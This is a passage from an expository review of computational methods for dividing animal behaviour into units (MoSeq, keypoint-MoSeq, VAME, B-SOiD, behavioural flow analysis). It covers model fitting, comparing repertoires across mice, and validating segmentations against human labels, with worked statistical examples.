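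No fixed table converts κ into milliseconds, so users fit the model, check the median syllable duration, change κ and fit again. The developers warn in the keypoint-MoSeq documentation that κ may at first need to change by a factor of ten or more. Published values differ enormously. *The dynamic state of a prefrontal–hypothalamic–midbrain circuit commands behavioral transitions* used the first version of MoSeq and set κ to 5, so that the median syllable lasted as long as the median gap between sudden changes in its data. *Social Exclusion Amplifies Behavioral Responses to Physical Pain via Insular Neuromodulation* used keypoint-MoSeq and set κ to at least a trillion for the first stage of fitting and at least a billion for the second. Readers can compare syllable durations between such studies, but not κ values.

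The prior also gives every syllable the same stickiness, although their durations can still differ once the model is fitted to data. *Disentangled Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* (2020) points out a related restriction, which is that the sum α + κ controls both how similar the syllables are in their chance of continuing and how similar they are in what follows them. Suppose a mouse's pauses lasted much longer than its darts, but its next movement never depended on its last. A small sum would fit the different durations and a large one would fit the lack of order, so no setting of this prior describes the mouse well.

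### Fitting the model

At the start, the program knows only the poses. It has to estimate the syllable sequence, the rule for each syllable and the transition matrix, and each of these depends on the others. Gibbs sampling begins with a rough guess and improves it in repeated rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. With the rules and the transition matrix held fixed, the program draws a new syllable sequence at random. A frame is likely to get a particular label if that syllable's rule predicts the pose well and the label fits with those of the neighbouring frames.
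2. With the sequence held fixed, the program collects all the frames that carry each label and draws a new *A*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ and *Q*ᵢ for that syllable. This resembles fitting a regression line, with some random variation in the result.
3. The program counts how often each syllable follows each other one, combines the counts with the prior, and draws a new β and a new transition matrix.

Fox and colleagues recommend drawing the labels for the whole sequence at once. A sampler that changes one frame's label at a time can get stuck, because relabelling a single frame in the middle of a long stretch creates two improbable switches, even if relabelling the entire stretch would improve the fit. Their method passes through the recording in one direction to add up the evidence, then in the other to draw the labels.

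The keypoint-MoSeq developers suggest fitting the model until the syllable sequence stabilises, which usually takes 200 to 500 rounds. Weinreb and colleagues needed about half an hour on a graphics processor to run 500 rounds on five hours of recordings.

### The depth-camera study

Wiltschko, Johnson and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Mapping Sub-Second Structure in Mouse Behavior*. They filmed 25 mice for 20 minutes each in a circular arena with an overhead depth camera. A depth camera measures its distance to each point, so every frame is a map of the height of the mouse's body. The Datta Lab uses a Microsoft Kinect that records 30 of these maps per second. Software isolated the mouse in each frame, rotated it to face a standard direction and reduced the frame to ten numbers.

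Before fitting any model, the researchers looked for a natural timescale in the data. Plots of the poses over time showed periods of slow change separated by fast transitions, which divided the recording into blocks that typically lasted 200 to 900 milliseconds. Using an algorithm that searches for sudden changes, they found a mean block length of 358 milliseconds. The similarity between a mouse's pose at one moment and its pose a little later had mostly disappeared after 400 milliseconds. Nearly all the frequencies that distinguished live mice from dead ones lay between one and six cycles per second.

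Only the search for sudden changes directly tests whether behaviour comes in pieces. The other two measurements show how quickly posture changes, and smoothly varying movement could also have a timescale, although simulated random walks did not reproduce the pattern in the mice. The blocks lasted about a third of a second on average, but their lengths varied widely, with a standard deviation of 495 milliseconds. If the borders had fallen completely at random, the standard deviation would have been about equal to the mean, and here it was larger. Mice therefore do not change movement at regular intervals.

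Wiltschko and colleagues then compared a family of models by how well each predicted recordings it had not been fitted to. In the simplest, a module of behaviour was a single fixed pose, and the modules followed one another in no particular order. Others added smooth movement within each module, transition probabilities between modules, or both. The autoregressive hidden Markov model, which has both, made the best predictions. This supports describing mouse movement as a sequence of short trajectories, at least over the alternatives the researchers tried.

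To test whether the model would find syllables in any data, they also generated artificial recordings that had the same correlations as the real ones, both between measurements and over time, but no modules. The model found no well-separated syllables in these recordings, whereas in the real data each syllable's rule explained its own examples better than any other rule did. When they refitted the model to the real data from 15 random starting points, the results agreed closely, with an R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models that predicted less well scored below 0.4.

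The mice reliably used about 60 syllables, including a walk, a pause and a low rear. The 51 most common covered 95% of frames, and 65 covered 99%. Their order was far from random. Each syllable led to about four others on average, ignoring transitions with a probability below 5%. The uncertainty about the next syllable, given the current one, was 3.78 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 14 equally likely syllables. If all transitions had been equally likely, it would have been 6.02 bits, equivalent to about 65 choices. Wiltschko and colleagues called these transition statistics the "grammar" of behaviour. When mice smelled a fox, the largest change was in this grammar.

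The syllables lasted about as long as the blocks the researchers had found without a model. Because the researchers had tuned the model to look for structure at that timescale, the match mainly shows that the tuning worked. The evidence for the timescale itself comes from the earlier measurements.

The number 60 is also specific to this dataset. Datta reports that about 40 syllables cover 95% of behaviour in a typical 30-minute experiment, compared with 51 in the 500 minutes of the 2015 study, and explains that the number of syllables a mouse has "depends on how much data you have". Separate models could therefore differ in their number of syllables merely because one had more data, so Wiltschko and colleagues fitted one model to all the groups of mice that they wanted to compare. The number also depends on which rare syllables researchers leave out. *Hunger modulates exploration through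 suppression of dopamine signaling*, for example, fitted 100 syllables and analysed the 58 that together covered 90% of frames.

### Why MoSeq failed on keypoints

Depth cameras are hard to set up and sensitive to reflections, so many laboratories wanted to run MoSeq on keypoints instead, but the results were poor. When Luxem and colleagues fitted an autoregressive hidden Markov model to their mouse tracking data, it switched between states much more rapidly than VAME did.

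Weinreb and colleagues investigated the cause by filming mice with depth and conventional cameras at the same time. They tracked eight keypoints from above, two on the ears and six along the middle of the back. The keypoints sped up sharply when depth MoSeq switched syllables, so they contained information about the syllable borders. But when they ran MoSeq on the keypoints, it produced implausibly short syllables whose borders mostly fell at other times.

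Those borders often coincided with jitter, the small, fast movements of a tracked point when the body part has not moved. In one five-second stretch, a mouse sat still while its keypoints kept shifting. The jitter was about as large as the disagreements between people who had marked the same images by hand, which suggests that much of it arises because a point such as "the middle of the back" has no exact location. To confirm that the mice were not making these movements, the team tracked the same body part with several cameras. Its overall path was similar across cameras, but the fast fluctuations around that path were unrelated from one camera to the next.

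The original model cannot represent tracking errors. It treats each keypoint as the true position of a point on the mouse, so it has to treat a sudden jump as movement, and stickiness gives only limited protection against false switches. Suppose the chance of staying in a syllable is 0.92 and the other 59 syllables share the rest equally. Leaving for a single frame and coming back is then more than 400,000 times less likely than staying. But if prediction errors are normally distributed, a pose that misses its prediction by slightly more than five standard deviations is less likely than an exact match by about the same factor. A larger jump makes two switches the better explanation if another syllable fits it well. Raising κ would suppress some of these false switches, but it would also make real switches less likely.

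One misplaced keypoint can also shift all the others. The software uses the line from the tail to the nose to rotate the mouse to a standard direction, so if the tracker misplaces the base of the tail, the whole body appears to rotate.

Weinreb and colleagues tried several ways of smoothing the keypoints to remove the jitter. A filter that removed fast fluctuations got rid of it, but also blurred the real transitions between syllables, which are fast too, so MoSeq could no longer find the borders. Two other common filters did not help. The researchers eventually estimated the tracking errors and the syllables together, which also gave better results than using tracking software trained to avoid jitter.

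### Keypoint-MoSeq

Keypoint-MoSeq has three levels. At the top is the syllable *z*ₜ, which follows the transition matrix. The syllable selects the rule by which the pose *x*ₜ changes, exactly as in the original model. The third level is new and turns the pose into the coordinates that the tracker reports:

*y*ₜₖ = *v*ₜ + *R*(*h*ₜ) × (*Cx*ₜ + *d*)ₖ + *u*ₜₖ

Here *y*ₜₖ is the observed position of keypoint *k* in frame *t*. The fixed matrix *C* and fixed list *d* convert the pose into the positions of all the keypoints on a centred mouse facing a standard direction, and the subscript *k* selects one of them. *R*(*h*ₜ) rotates that point to match the mouse's heading, *h*ₜ, and *v*ₜ moves it to the mouse's location. The last term, *u*ₜₖ, is the tracking error.

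The original model treated the pose as data, but here the program estimates it along with the location, the heading and the size of the errors. If all the keypoints appear to rotate at once, the program can correct the heading for that frame without changing the pose.

How the model handles a single jumping point depends on how large *u*ₜₖ is likely to be. The variance of *u*ₜₖ is σₖ² × *s*ₜₖ, where σₖ² is the usual noise of that keypoint and *s*ₜₖ is a multiplier for that keypoint in that frame. Before the program compares the point with the pose, the expected multiplier is about 1 if the tracker's confidence was high and about 100 if it was low. The program then updates this value based on how far the point lies from its position predicted by the pose.

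Suppose a keypoint usually has an error of about one pixel, the tracker was confident, and the point suddenly jumps 20 pixels while the other seven stay where they were. With the settings that Weinreb and colleagues used, the typical value of the multiplier rises to (5 × 1 + 20²)/(5 + 2), or about 58. The expected error for that point is now the square root of 58, about 7.6 pixels, so the jump is only 2.6 times the expected error instead of 20 times. The point therefore has little influence on the estimated pose, which can continue smoothly under the same syllable. When a mouse really turns, many keypoints move together in a way that some syllable's rule predicts, so a change of pose explains the data better than a set of separate errors.

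Keypoint-MoSeq first fits the simpler two-level model to a fixed set of poses to get starting values, then fits all three levels by Gibbs sampling. On the same recordings, its borders lined up better than the older model's with sudden changes in the keypoints and with the borders from depth MoSeq, and they fell less often where the tracker had low confidence. When the team erased one to eight keypoints for up to three seconds, Keypoint-MoSeq also preserved the original labels and borders better than the older model did. Because the model estimates noise itself, its developers advise supplying raw, unsmoothed keypoints.

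In the open-field recordings, keypoint-MoSeq found 25 syllables that people could easily tell apart, including several kinds of turn. Their median duration was about 400 milliseconds because the researchers had adjusted κ for each dataset to produce that figure. The developers recommend the same target for all rodents, citing earlier studies of behaviour and brain activity. If a laboratory follows this recommendation, a median of about 400 milliseconds in its results is therefore not independent evidence that mouse behaviour is organised at that scale.

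### What the models miss

Each fitted model describes behaviour at one timescale. Users can choose a shorter target duration, which in fly recordings divides running into the phases of a stride, but a single model cannot represent both the run and its strides. MotionMapper can find units of very different lengths in one analysis, although it does not account for their order.

The result also varies with the random seed, the number that sets the program's random draws. Weinreb and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same data gave slightly different segmentations. Gibbs sampling could in principle show how probable each possible segmentation is, but this would take too long in practice. They recommend fitting the model several times and scoring each run by how well its movement rules explain the poses estimated by the other runs. The score favours runs that resemble the rest, so it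 helps researchers avoid an outlier but cannot detect a mistake that most of the runs share. Researchers can also repeat their later analyses on every run and check that the conclusions hold.

If the animals vary a lot in size, keypoint-MoSeq may split one behaviour into several syllables, and its developers advise fitting separate models to adults and pups.

Rare behaviours are the hardest to capture because the program learns each syllable from repeated examples. Longer recordings help because the number of syllables grows with the data, but users tend to discard the least common syllables. By default, keypoint-MoSeq omits any syllable that makes up less than 0.5% of all occurrences from its plots and example videos. If a mouse starts a new syllable every half-second, a movement it makes 30 times an hour falls below that limit. Weinreb and colleagues note that supervised methods may catch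 rare events that their program misses.

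## Comparing repertoires and detecting abnormal animals

Once a program has labelled a recording, the animal's behaviour is a sequence of units. No two mice do the same things in exactly the same order, so researchers usually summarise each sequence in a few statistics and compare those.

### Measuring a repertoire

The simplest summary is a usage vector, which lists the usage of every unit. It ignores the order of the units, which the transition matrix captures. Researchers often remove consecutive repeats of a label before counting transitions, so that 60 frames of walking count as one walk.

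Suppose two mice use only three units, and each mouse makes 100 transitions:

| Transition | Mouse A | Mouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to pause | 30 | 20 |
| Walk to rear | 10 | 20 |
| Pause to walk | 30 | 40 |
| Pause to rear | 10 | 0 |
| Rear to walk | 10 | 0 |
| Rear to pause | 10 | 20 |

Each mouse walks 40 times, pauses 40 times and rears 20 times, so both have the usage vector (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Their sequences differ, because mouse B always pauses after rearing and never rears after a pause. Dividing each transition count by the total for its starting unit gives the transition probabilities. For example, mouse A goes from walking to pausing with probability 30/40, or 0.75, and mouse B with probability 0.5.

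Entropy measures how unpredictable behaviour is. The entropy of a usage vector *p* is:

*H* = −∑ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

This comes to 1.52 bits for both mice, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three units. The entropy rate measures the uncertainty that remains about the next unit when the current one is known:

*h* = −∑ *p*ᵢ ∑ πᵢⱼ log₂ πᵢⱼ

Here πᵢⱼ is the probability of going from unit *i* to unit *j*. The entropy rate is 0.85 bits for mouse A but only 0.40 for mouse B, whose next unit is certain after every pause and every rear.

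Researchers also calculate distances between repertoires, such as the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between corresponding entries. It is zero for the two usage vectors and 60 for the two columns of transition counts. Because the second distance uses counts, it also depends on how active an animal is. A mouse that made each of mouse A's transitions twice as often would be at a distance of 100 from mouse A, even though their transition probabilities would be identical.

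Comparing probabilities avoids this, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite when one animal makes a transition that the other never makes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two and then averages the results. It is zero for identical distributions and one bit for distributions with nothing in common. For the two mice's transitions after a pause, it is about 0.14 bits.

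A single number summarising a repertoire can miss a large change in behaviour. Overman, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the repertoire of age-related behavioral changes in Drosophila melanogaster*, filmed about 300 fruit flies aged up to 70 days and used MotionMapper to divide their behaviour into 122 units. Young females were very active and older ones increasingly idle, while males were most active in middle life. Yet the entropy of the flies' behaviour showed no trend with age in either sex.

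### Mice that smell a fox

Wiltschko and colleagues used these measures to study how fear changes behaviour. They made 20-minute recordings of mice in a square box, 24 under ordinary conditions and 15 with a chemical from fox odour flowing into one quarter of the box. They fitted one MoSeq model to both sets of recordings.

The mice sniffed the quarter with the odour, then avoided it and stayed still for long periods, which biologists call freezing. Mice in the ordinary recordings did little of this, yet the model found no new syllables. The frightened mice used the same syllables as before, some more often and some less, and linked them differently.

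The clearest change was in the order of the syllables. The most common sequence of three freezing syllables occurred 716 times in 300 minutes with the odour and 17 times in 480 minutes without it, a rate about 67 times as high. The entropy rate fell from 3.92 to 3.66 bits, so the frightened mice were slightly more predictable. The mice also performed one type of investigatory rear about as often as before but concentrated it in the quarter with the odour, a change that neither usage nor transitions would reveal.

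The absence of new syllables is partly due to the model's timescale. A freeze can last many seconds, but a syllable typically lasts a fraction of a second, so a long freeze appears as a chain of short pauses. A model with longer units might have classified freezing as a new unit. The setting was also very simple. According to Harvard Magazine's *A Language of Behavior?*, the researchers suspect mice may have thousands of syllables in more natural surroundings.

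Some abnormal behaviour does produce new units. In the same study, four mice with two copies of a mutation that disturbs their gait had a waddling syllable that normal mice lacked. Six mice with one copy looked normal to the eye and did not waddle, but they overused the same four pausing syllables as the waddling mice. Strong light stimulation of the motor cortex made mice spin in two ways they otherwise never did, while weaker stimulation mostly increased ordinary forward movements. Searching only for new units would therefore have missed the frightened mice, the mice with one copy of the mutation and much of the effect of weak stimulation.

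### Telling drugs apart

The developers of MoSeq later tested whether syllable usage could identify which drug a mouse had received. They injected 673 male mice with saline or one of 15 drugs that act on the brain, in 30 combinations of drug and dose, and filmed each mouse once for 20 minutes in a round arena. The model divided their behaviour into about 90 syllables. For comparison, the researchers also summarised each mouse by conventional measures: speed, position, and body length and height.

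They then trained a classifier on some of the mice and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 500 different splits. They scored it with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of mice labelled with a drug that had really received it, and recall *R*, the share of mice given that drug that the classifier found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Syllable usage scored 0.62 on average, the conventional measures 0.40, and shuffled labels 0.05. Syllable usage was better for 14 of the 16 treatments. It also separated antipsychotics that slow mice down in different ways, even when the mice moved at similar speeds. Identifying the dose as well as the drug was harder, but syllable usage did better than the conventional measures there too.

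Adding transitions to syllable usage did not improve the score. Order can matter a great deal, as it did with the fox odour, but a transition matrix for 90 syllables has about 8,000 entries, and 20 minutes of behaviour gives a poor estimate of most of them. A few syllables, typically five and nearly always fewer than 15, contained most of the information needed to tell a drug from the others.

The classifier could choose only among treatments it had been trained on. When the researchers left one drug out of training, it assigned mice given that drug to other drugs, often to one with similar effects. This helps show which drugs are alike, but such a classifier cannot identify behaviour unlike any it was trained on. Von Ziegler and colleagues also object that the study compared each group with all the others combined instead of with its own controls, which may overstate the power to detect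 effects.

### Disease models

In *Machine learning reveals prominent spontaneous behavioral changes and treatment efficacy*, Miller, Luxem and colleagues (2024) studied mice with mutations that cause Alzheimer's disease in people. They filmed 18 of these mice and 14 normal littermates for 25 minutes each, at about 13 months of age, and used VAME to divide their behaviour into 30 units. The two groups differed in how much they used eight of these units. The affected mice also switched between units more often and in a less predictable order, whereas the fox odour made behaviour more predictable. The researchers found no such differences in a group aged about six months.

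In a second type of Alzheimer's mouse, 17 of 30 units differed. Most of these differences shrank or disappeared in mice that also had a mutation that stops a blood-clotting protein from activating immune cells in the brain. This suggests that repertoires can show whether a treatment works.

Miller and colleagues also tested how well unit usage identified individual mice of the first type. It correctly classified 83.3% of the affected mice and 92.9% of the normal ones. Distance, speed, time and location from the same videos gave 77.8% and 50.0%, so unit usage mainly reduced how many normal mice were misclassified as affected. But these percentages come from only 32 mice, each described by 30 usage values, so a classifier could easily exploit chance differences. The researchers had also chosen between two ways of grouping the movements by checking which classified the mice better, and this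 favours a high score. Keypoint-MoSeq provides stronger support, because it divided the same videos differently and also found altered behaviour in the affected mice.

Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which MoSeq found previously undetected patterns of behaviour linked to epileptic activity. But a clearly defined syllable is not always informative about disease. In *Behavioral and brain-wide neural signatures of sundowning in Alzheimer’s disease*, keypoint-MoSeq found a syllable that resembled entering the dark arms of a maze, but this syllable did not distinguish affected mice from controls at either time of day.

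Sometimes abnormal and normal animals show no detectable difference in their whole repertoires. *Behavioral signature of trihexyphenidyl in the TOR1A (DYT1) knockin mouse model* (Abdal Qader, Donsante and colleagues, 2025) compared seven normal mice with ten carrying a mutation for dystonia, a disorder of involuntary movement. The mutation alters the mice's brains but causes no obvious movement problems. MoSeq found 44 syllables, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two groups' transition matrices was no larger than expected by chance. A drug for dystonia strongly changed the transitions in both groups, but it also made the mice run much further, so simply measuring distance would also have detected its effect. With only 17 mice, the study could have missed a small effect of the mutation.

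### The effect of company

Normal animals also change their repertoires when their circumstances change. Ritter, Shipley and colleagues (2025), in *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice*, filmed 20 female mice alone and, four weeks later, in pairs. They analysed 20 minutes of each recording with keypoint-MoSeq. Usage changed for eight of the 32 syllables common enough to analyse, and most of these eight involved little movement in any particular direction.

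The researchers also calculated each syllable's eigenvector centrality, a score that is high when likely transitions connect a syllable to other high-scoring syllables. This score changed for five of the eight syllables and for none of the other 24. Most of the changes depended on how near the other mouse was. Only two of the eight syllables were more or less common during active contact than at other times, and no syllable or sequence was exclusive to a particular social act, such as approaching the other mouse.

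Every mouse was four weeks older when it met a partner and had been in the arena before, so age and experience may explain part of the difference. Even so, a healthy mouse with a partner could look abnormal compared with a baseline recorded from mice alone.

### Behavioural flow fingerprints

Testing every unit separately creates a multiple comparisons problem. If a treatment has no effect and researchers test 70 units, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they can expect three or four false findings. Testing the 1,753 different transitions that von Ziegler and colleagues observed between their 70 clusters would likewise produce about 88 on average. Statistical corrections prevent false findings by requiring stronger evidence for each result, but they also hide real effects. In the comparison of socially stressed mice with controls, no transition remained significant after correction.

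Behavioural flow analysis replaces the many tests with one. It averages the transition counts *x*ⱼₖ within each group and calculates the Manhattan distance between the averages:

*D* = ∑ |mean *x*ⱼₖ(control) − mean *x*ⱼₖ(treated)|

The sum runs over every pair of clusters *j* and *k*. Even two groups of untreated mice would differ somewhat, so the program shuffles the group labels 1,000 times and recalculates *D* each time. This shows how large the distance tends to be when group membership means nothing. The result is:

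*z* = (*D* − mean of shuffled distances) / standard deviation of shuffled distances

For the 30 stressed mice and 29 controls, *z* was 5.72, which corresponds to a probability of about five in a billion. This probability depends on the assumption that the shuffled distances follow a bell curve, which is needed because 1,000 shuffles are too few to estimate a probability far below one in 1,000 directly. As a check, von Ziegler and colleagues randomly split the controls into two groups, and the method found no difference between them.

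The single test can detect effects that separate tests of each cluster and transition miss. Forty-five minutes after a stressful swim, no individual cluster or transition differed significantly between the 15 mice that swam and 15 controls, but the flow as a whole did. The effect was gone a day later. However, the test does not show which behaviours changed, and the change may be simple, such as more movement. In *GrimACE*, two pain-relief regimes gave different flows only at four hours, when one group also showed a burst of movement.

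A behavioural flow fingerprint describes one animal. With 25 clusters, an animal's transition matrix has 625 entries. The program subtracts the average matrix of the controls in the same experiment, then uses UMAP to plot the result as one point on a two-dimensional map. On a map of several experiments, mice given treatments that release the stress chemical noradrenaline shifted in the same direction from the controls, while two kinds of chronic stress shifted mice in two other directions. But many stressed mice lay among the controls.

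### Applying old units to new recordings

These comparisons work only if a unit refers to the same behaviour in every recording. In the Alzheimer's study, Miller and colleagues trained a separate VAME network for each type of mouse. Unit 2 was a form of rearing in one analysis and a form of running in the other, so readers cannot use the unit numbers to match the eight altered units in the first analysis with the 17 in the second.

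One solution is to fit a single model to all the data, as Wiltschko and colleagues did with the fox odour, but this means refitting it whenever new recordings arrive. Label transfer applies units learned on one dataset to new recordings. von Ziegler and colleagues trained their neural network on 60 mice from three experiments. When they applied it to two further experiments in the same set-up, the control mice had similar patterns of transitions, and the clusters for the start and end of a rear still corresponded to those movements.

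Mlost and colleagues consider keypoint-MoSeq the most dependable method for label transfer, because it can apply the same linear transformation to new keypoints and then run its fitted model on them directly. They report that B-SOiD's classifier fails when new data differ enough from the training data, and that VAME has no built-in way to transfer labels.

A model applied to new recordings can label behaviour only with the units it learned in training. If researchers had trained a model only on normal mice and then applied it to the waddling mutants, it would have labelled the waddle as the known syllable that fitted best. Changes in the recording can cause the opposite error. A new camera angle might make ordinary walking look like another unit, so healthy mice would appear to behave differently. Testing the model on held-out data from the original set-up reveals neither problem. Recording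 untreated animals in the new set-up can reveal the second, because they should use each unit as often as the original controls did.

Wiltschko and colleagues suggested comparing new data with a standard dataset whose syllables could be fixed or allowed to change. Keeping the syllables fixed makes experiments easier to compare, while allowing them to change lets researchers account for new behaviour.

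### From groups to individuals

Nearly all these studies compare groups of animals, which is much easier than deciding whether one animal is abnormal. The animals are of similar age and breeding and are recorded in the same arena for the same length of time, and the researchers know which ones they treated and when. Averaging over a group also removes much of the variation between individuals, so even a small effect can be statistically clear.

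The swim experiment shows how much harder. von Ziegler and colleagues gave each mouse a likeness score:

score = log(*d*_control / *d*_treated)

The two distances measure how far the mouse's transition matrix is from the median matrix of each group, leaving out the mouse itself. The score is positive if the mouse is closer to the treated group. The average scores of the swim-stressed mice and the controls differed by 0.53 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible cut-off would classify only about 60% of the mice correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Yet the probability of so large a difference in flow arising by chance was about one in 1,000.

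In another experiment, the researchers did use the score to sort individuals. They gave 20 mice a series of strong electric shocks and recorded them in an open arena the next day. Ten of the 20 had scores within the range of the 15 controls, so the score missed half of the shocked mice. The other ten froze more, and for longer, when the researchers tested their fear over the following six days, so the score had captured a real difference between individuals.

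The range of the controls is also an unreliable limit. If scores vary at random among healthy mice, a sixteenth control has about a one-in-eight chance of falling outside the range of the first 15. The score also requires examples of treated animals, which are unavailable when nobody knows what kind of abnormality to expect.

Shorter recordings make the task even harder. A mouse that starts a new unit every half-second makes only about 120 transitions in a minute, so most of the 625 entries in its transition matrix will be zero even if the mouse is normal.

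## How behavioural segmentations are validated

The algorithms described so far will label almost any recording, even one in which the only movement is tracking noise, so finding 25 units is not evidence that an animal has 25 behaviours. Researchers therefore check a segmentation against human labels, repeated runs of the algorithm, measurements from other instruments, and artificial data. These checks catch different errors, so a segmentation that passes one can still fail another.

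### How well people agree

Human labels are the obvious standard, but people label the same video differently. For *The Mouse Action Recognition System (MARS) software pipeline for automated analysis*, eight experienced annotators scored ten videos of mice for close investigation, mounting and attack, using written descriptions of each behaviour. Two marked much longer bouts of some behaviours, and the researchers left both annotators out of the main analysis. The other six still disagreed about when a behaviour began, when investigation turned into attack, and whether two bouts in quick succession counted as one. Agreement was lower in videos where the bouts were short.

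All eight annotators scored two of the videos again at least ten months later. For attack and investigation, their new labels agreed better with their own earlier labels than with other people's. Much of the disagreement between annotators therefore comes from lasting differences in how they define a behaviour, so a "correct" set of labels partly reflects whose definitions a study adopted.

*DeepAction* reports how often two independent groups agreed when labelling the same mouse videos from two public collections. They agreed 78.3% of the time on videos of mice in their home cages and 69.7% of the time on CRIM13. A program that agrees with one group much more often than this has probably learned that group's labelling habits.

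Percentages also exaggerate agreement on rare behaviours. Suppose two people watch 100 frames and each marks five of them as a left turn, but they have only two of those frames in common. They agree on 94 frames, mainly because both left most frames unmarked. Cohen's kappa (unrelated to the stickiness setting in MoSeq) corrects for this:

Cohen's kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.94. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905. Kappa is therefore only 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

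Comparing bouts instead of frames shows whether two people noticed the same events. *JAX Animal Behavior System (JABS), a genetics-informed, end-to-end advanced behavioral phenotyping platform* compared classifiers that had learned left and right turns from two different annotators. The classifiers disagreed mostly at the beginnings and ends of bouts, and agreement was much better when the researchers counted two bouts as a match if they overlapped by at least half. But this comparison also ignores small timing errors, so human labels are a better test of what a unit contains than of exactly where it starts. This matters for MoSeq because its main claim is that it finds the moments when one movement changes to another.

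### Scoring a segmentation against human labels

An algorithm's units have no names and rarely correspond one to one with human categories. Researchers therefore use scores that measure how similarly two labellings group the frames.

The Rand index is the share of all pairs of frames that the two labellings treat alike, either by putting both frames in the same category or by separating them. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects this for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

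ARI = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index)

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a frame's unit reduces uncertainty about its human label. The reduction, *I*, is in bits, and dividing it by the average entropy of the two labellings puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

NMI = *I* / [(*H*_human + *H*_program) / 2]

Purity, a simpler score, is the share of frames whose human label matches the most common human label in their unit.

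Suppose a person labels eight frames as four of walking followed by four of rearing. A program puts the boundary in the same place but splits the rear into two frames of rising and two of coming down. The eight frames make 28 pairs, and the two labellings agree on whether the frames share a label in 24 of them, so the Rand index is 0.86. Random labellings with units of these sizes would score 0.53 on average, which makes the ARI 0.70. For NMI, the program's label for a frame determines the human label, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the human labels, which is 1 bit. The program's labels have an entropy of 1.5 bits. Dividing the mutual information by the mean of the two entropies, 1.25 bits, gives an NMI of 0.80.

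| Program's labels for the eight frames | ARI | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right border, but the rear split in two | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Two units, with the border one frame late | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| A new unit for every frame | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The segmentation in the last row is useless, yet it has perfect purity and an NMI only slightly below that of the nearly correct segmentation above it. Both scores tend to favour programs that produce many units.

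Mlost and colleagues tested this with artificial labels. They started with three human categories, such as "walking and sniffing", and invented segmentations that divided them more finely. One had four units and was 75% accurate, while another had ten units and was 50% accurate. The ten-unit version scored higher on every measure they tried except purity and a modified ARI. When they assigned frames to units at random, the number of units noticeably affected every measure except the modified ARI.

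Weinreb and colleagues used NMI and similar scores to compare how closely keypoint-MoSeq, which they developed, and three other programs, B-SOiD, VAME and MotionMapper, matched human labels. One set of videos was labelled for walking, rearing and two kinds of grooming, and the other for mounting, investigation and attack between two mice. The researchers mostly ran the other programs with default settings, but also tried many alternatives and set VAME to produce roughly as many units as keypoint-MoSeq. Over 20 fits of each program, keypoint-MoSeq had the highest NMI on both sets, though the researchers call its overall advantage modest. In every fit, it found at least one unit specific to each of the three social behaviours, whereas the other programs consistently did so for only one of the three.

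Keypoint-MoSeq did less well in a later test. *Learning When Visual Context Matters for Mouse Behavior Analysis* (2026) applied it and other programs to recordings of three mice in which people had labelled chasing, huddling and two kinds of contact. The researchers gave each unit the human label it matched most often. Even so, keypoint-MoSeq's labels changed many times within single bouts marked by the annotators. The researchers were also promoting their own program, which came out best.

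Such results depend partly on how well the labels suit the program. Su, Li and Wu (2026) note in *MICE* that a bout of sniffing lasts about a second and an attack several seconds, so a program with 400-millisecond units will divide an attack into many pieces. They also object that models that encode each animal separately discard the interaction between animals. Keypoint-MoSeq, for example, describes one body at a time, but the same posture can occur in a huddle and in a contact.

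Some researchers train a decoder, a small model that predicts the human label from the program's output. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) used one to compare four programs on 200 clips of 200 frames each, which experts had spent about 40 hours labelling in six categories. A decoder shows whether the output contains the information in the human labels. It can succeed even when a program splits walking across ten units, so its success is only weak evidence that the units are well chosen.

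### Scores that need no labels

Internal scores measure how compact and well separated the clusters are, using only the data and the program's own labels. The most common is the silhouette score. For each data point, *a* is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and *b* is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

If a frame's average distance is 2 to the other frames in its cluster and 5 to those in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (5 − 2)/5, or 0.6. A value near 0 means the frame lies between two clusters, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster than to its own. A segmentation's score is the average silhouette of all its frames.

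A high silhouette score can help a researcher who wants clearly separated categories, but silhouette scores are a poor basis for comparing programs. The distances used to calculate them depend on how each program represents the data, and B-SOiD has an advantage because it uses UMAP, which bunches similar points together. The score also favours compact, rounded clusters. A keypoint-MoSeq syllable is defined by how posture changes over time, so frames from a single rear can differ widely in posture and still belong to the same syllable.

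### Four programs on the same videos

Mlost and colleagues show how much the choice of score matters. They filmed 56 mice from above for ten minutes each and ran four programs on the recordings:

| Program | Units | Median duration | Silhouette | Modified ARI | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-SOiD | 12 | 0.44 s | Best | Joint best | Slightly lower |
| Keypoint-MoSeq | 24 | 0.72 s | Worst | Joint best | High |
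| Behavioural flow analysis | 25 | 0.68 s | Middling | Third | High |
| VAME | 40 | 0.46 s | Middling | Worst | Slightly lower |

Keypoint-MoSeq ranks last or joint first, depending on the score. The programs all analysed the same mice, but the number of units they found varies more than threefold. At most one of these numbers could be the true size of the mice's repertoire, and the comparison doesn't show which.

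The evidence behind the rankings is thin. The scores against human labels come from 1,000 frames from each of three mice, about two minutes of behaviour, divided among ten categories. Three experts agreed on a label for every frame, so the paper gives no measure of how much they would have differed working alone. Mlost and colleagues acknowledge that their camera angle and frame rate may have disadvantaged VAME. The paper also gives two different medians for keypoint-MoSeq, 0.72 seconds in the results and 0.52 in the methods.

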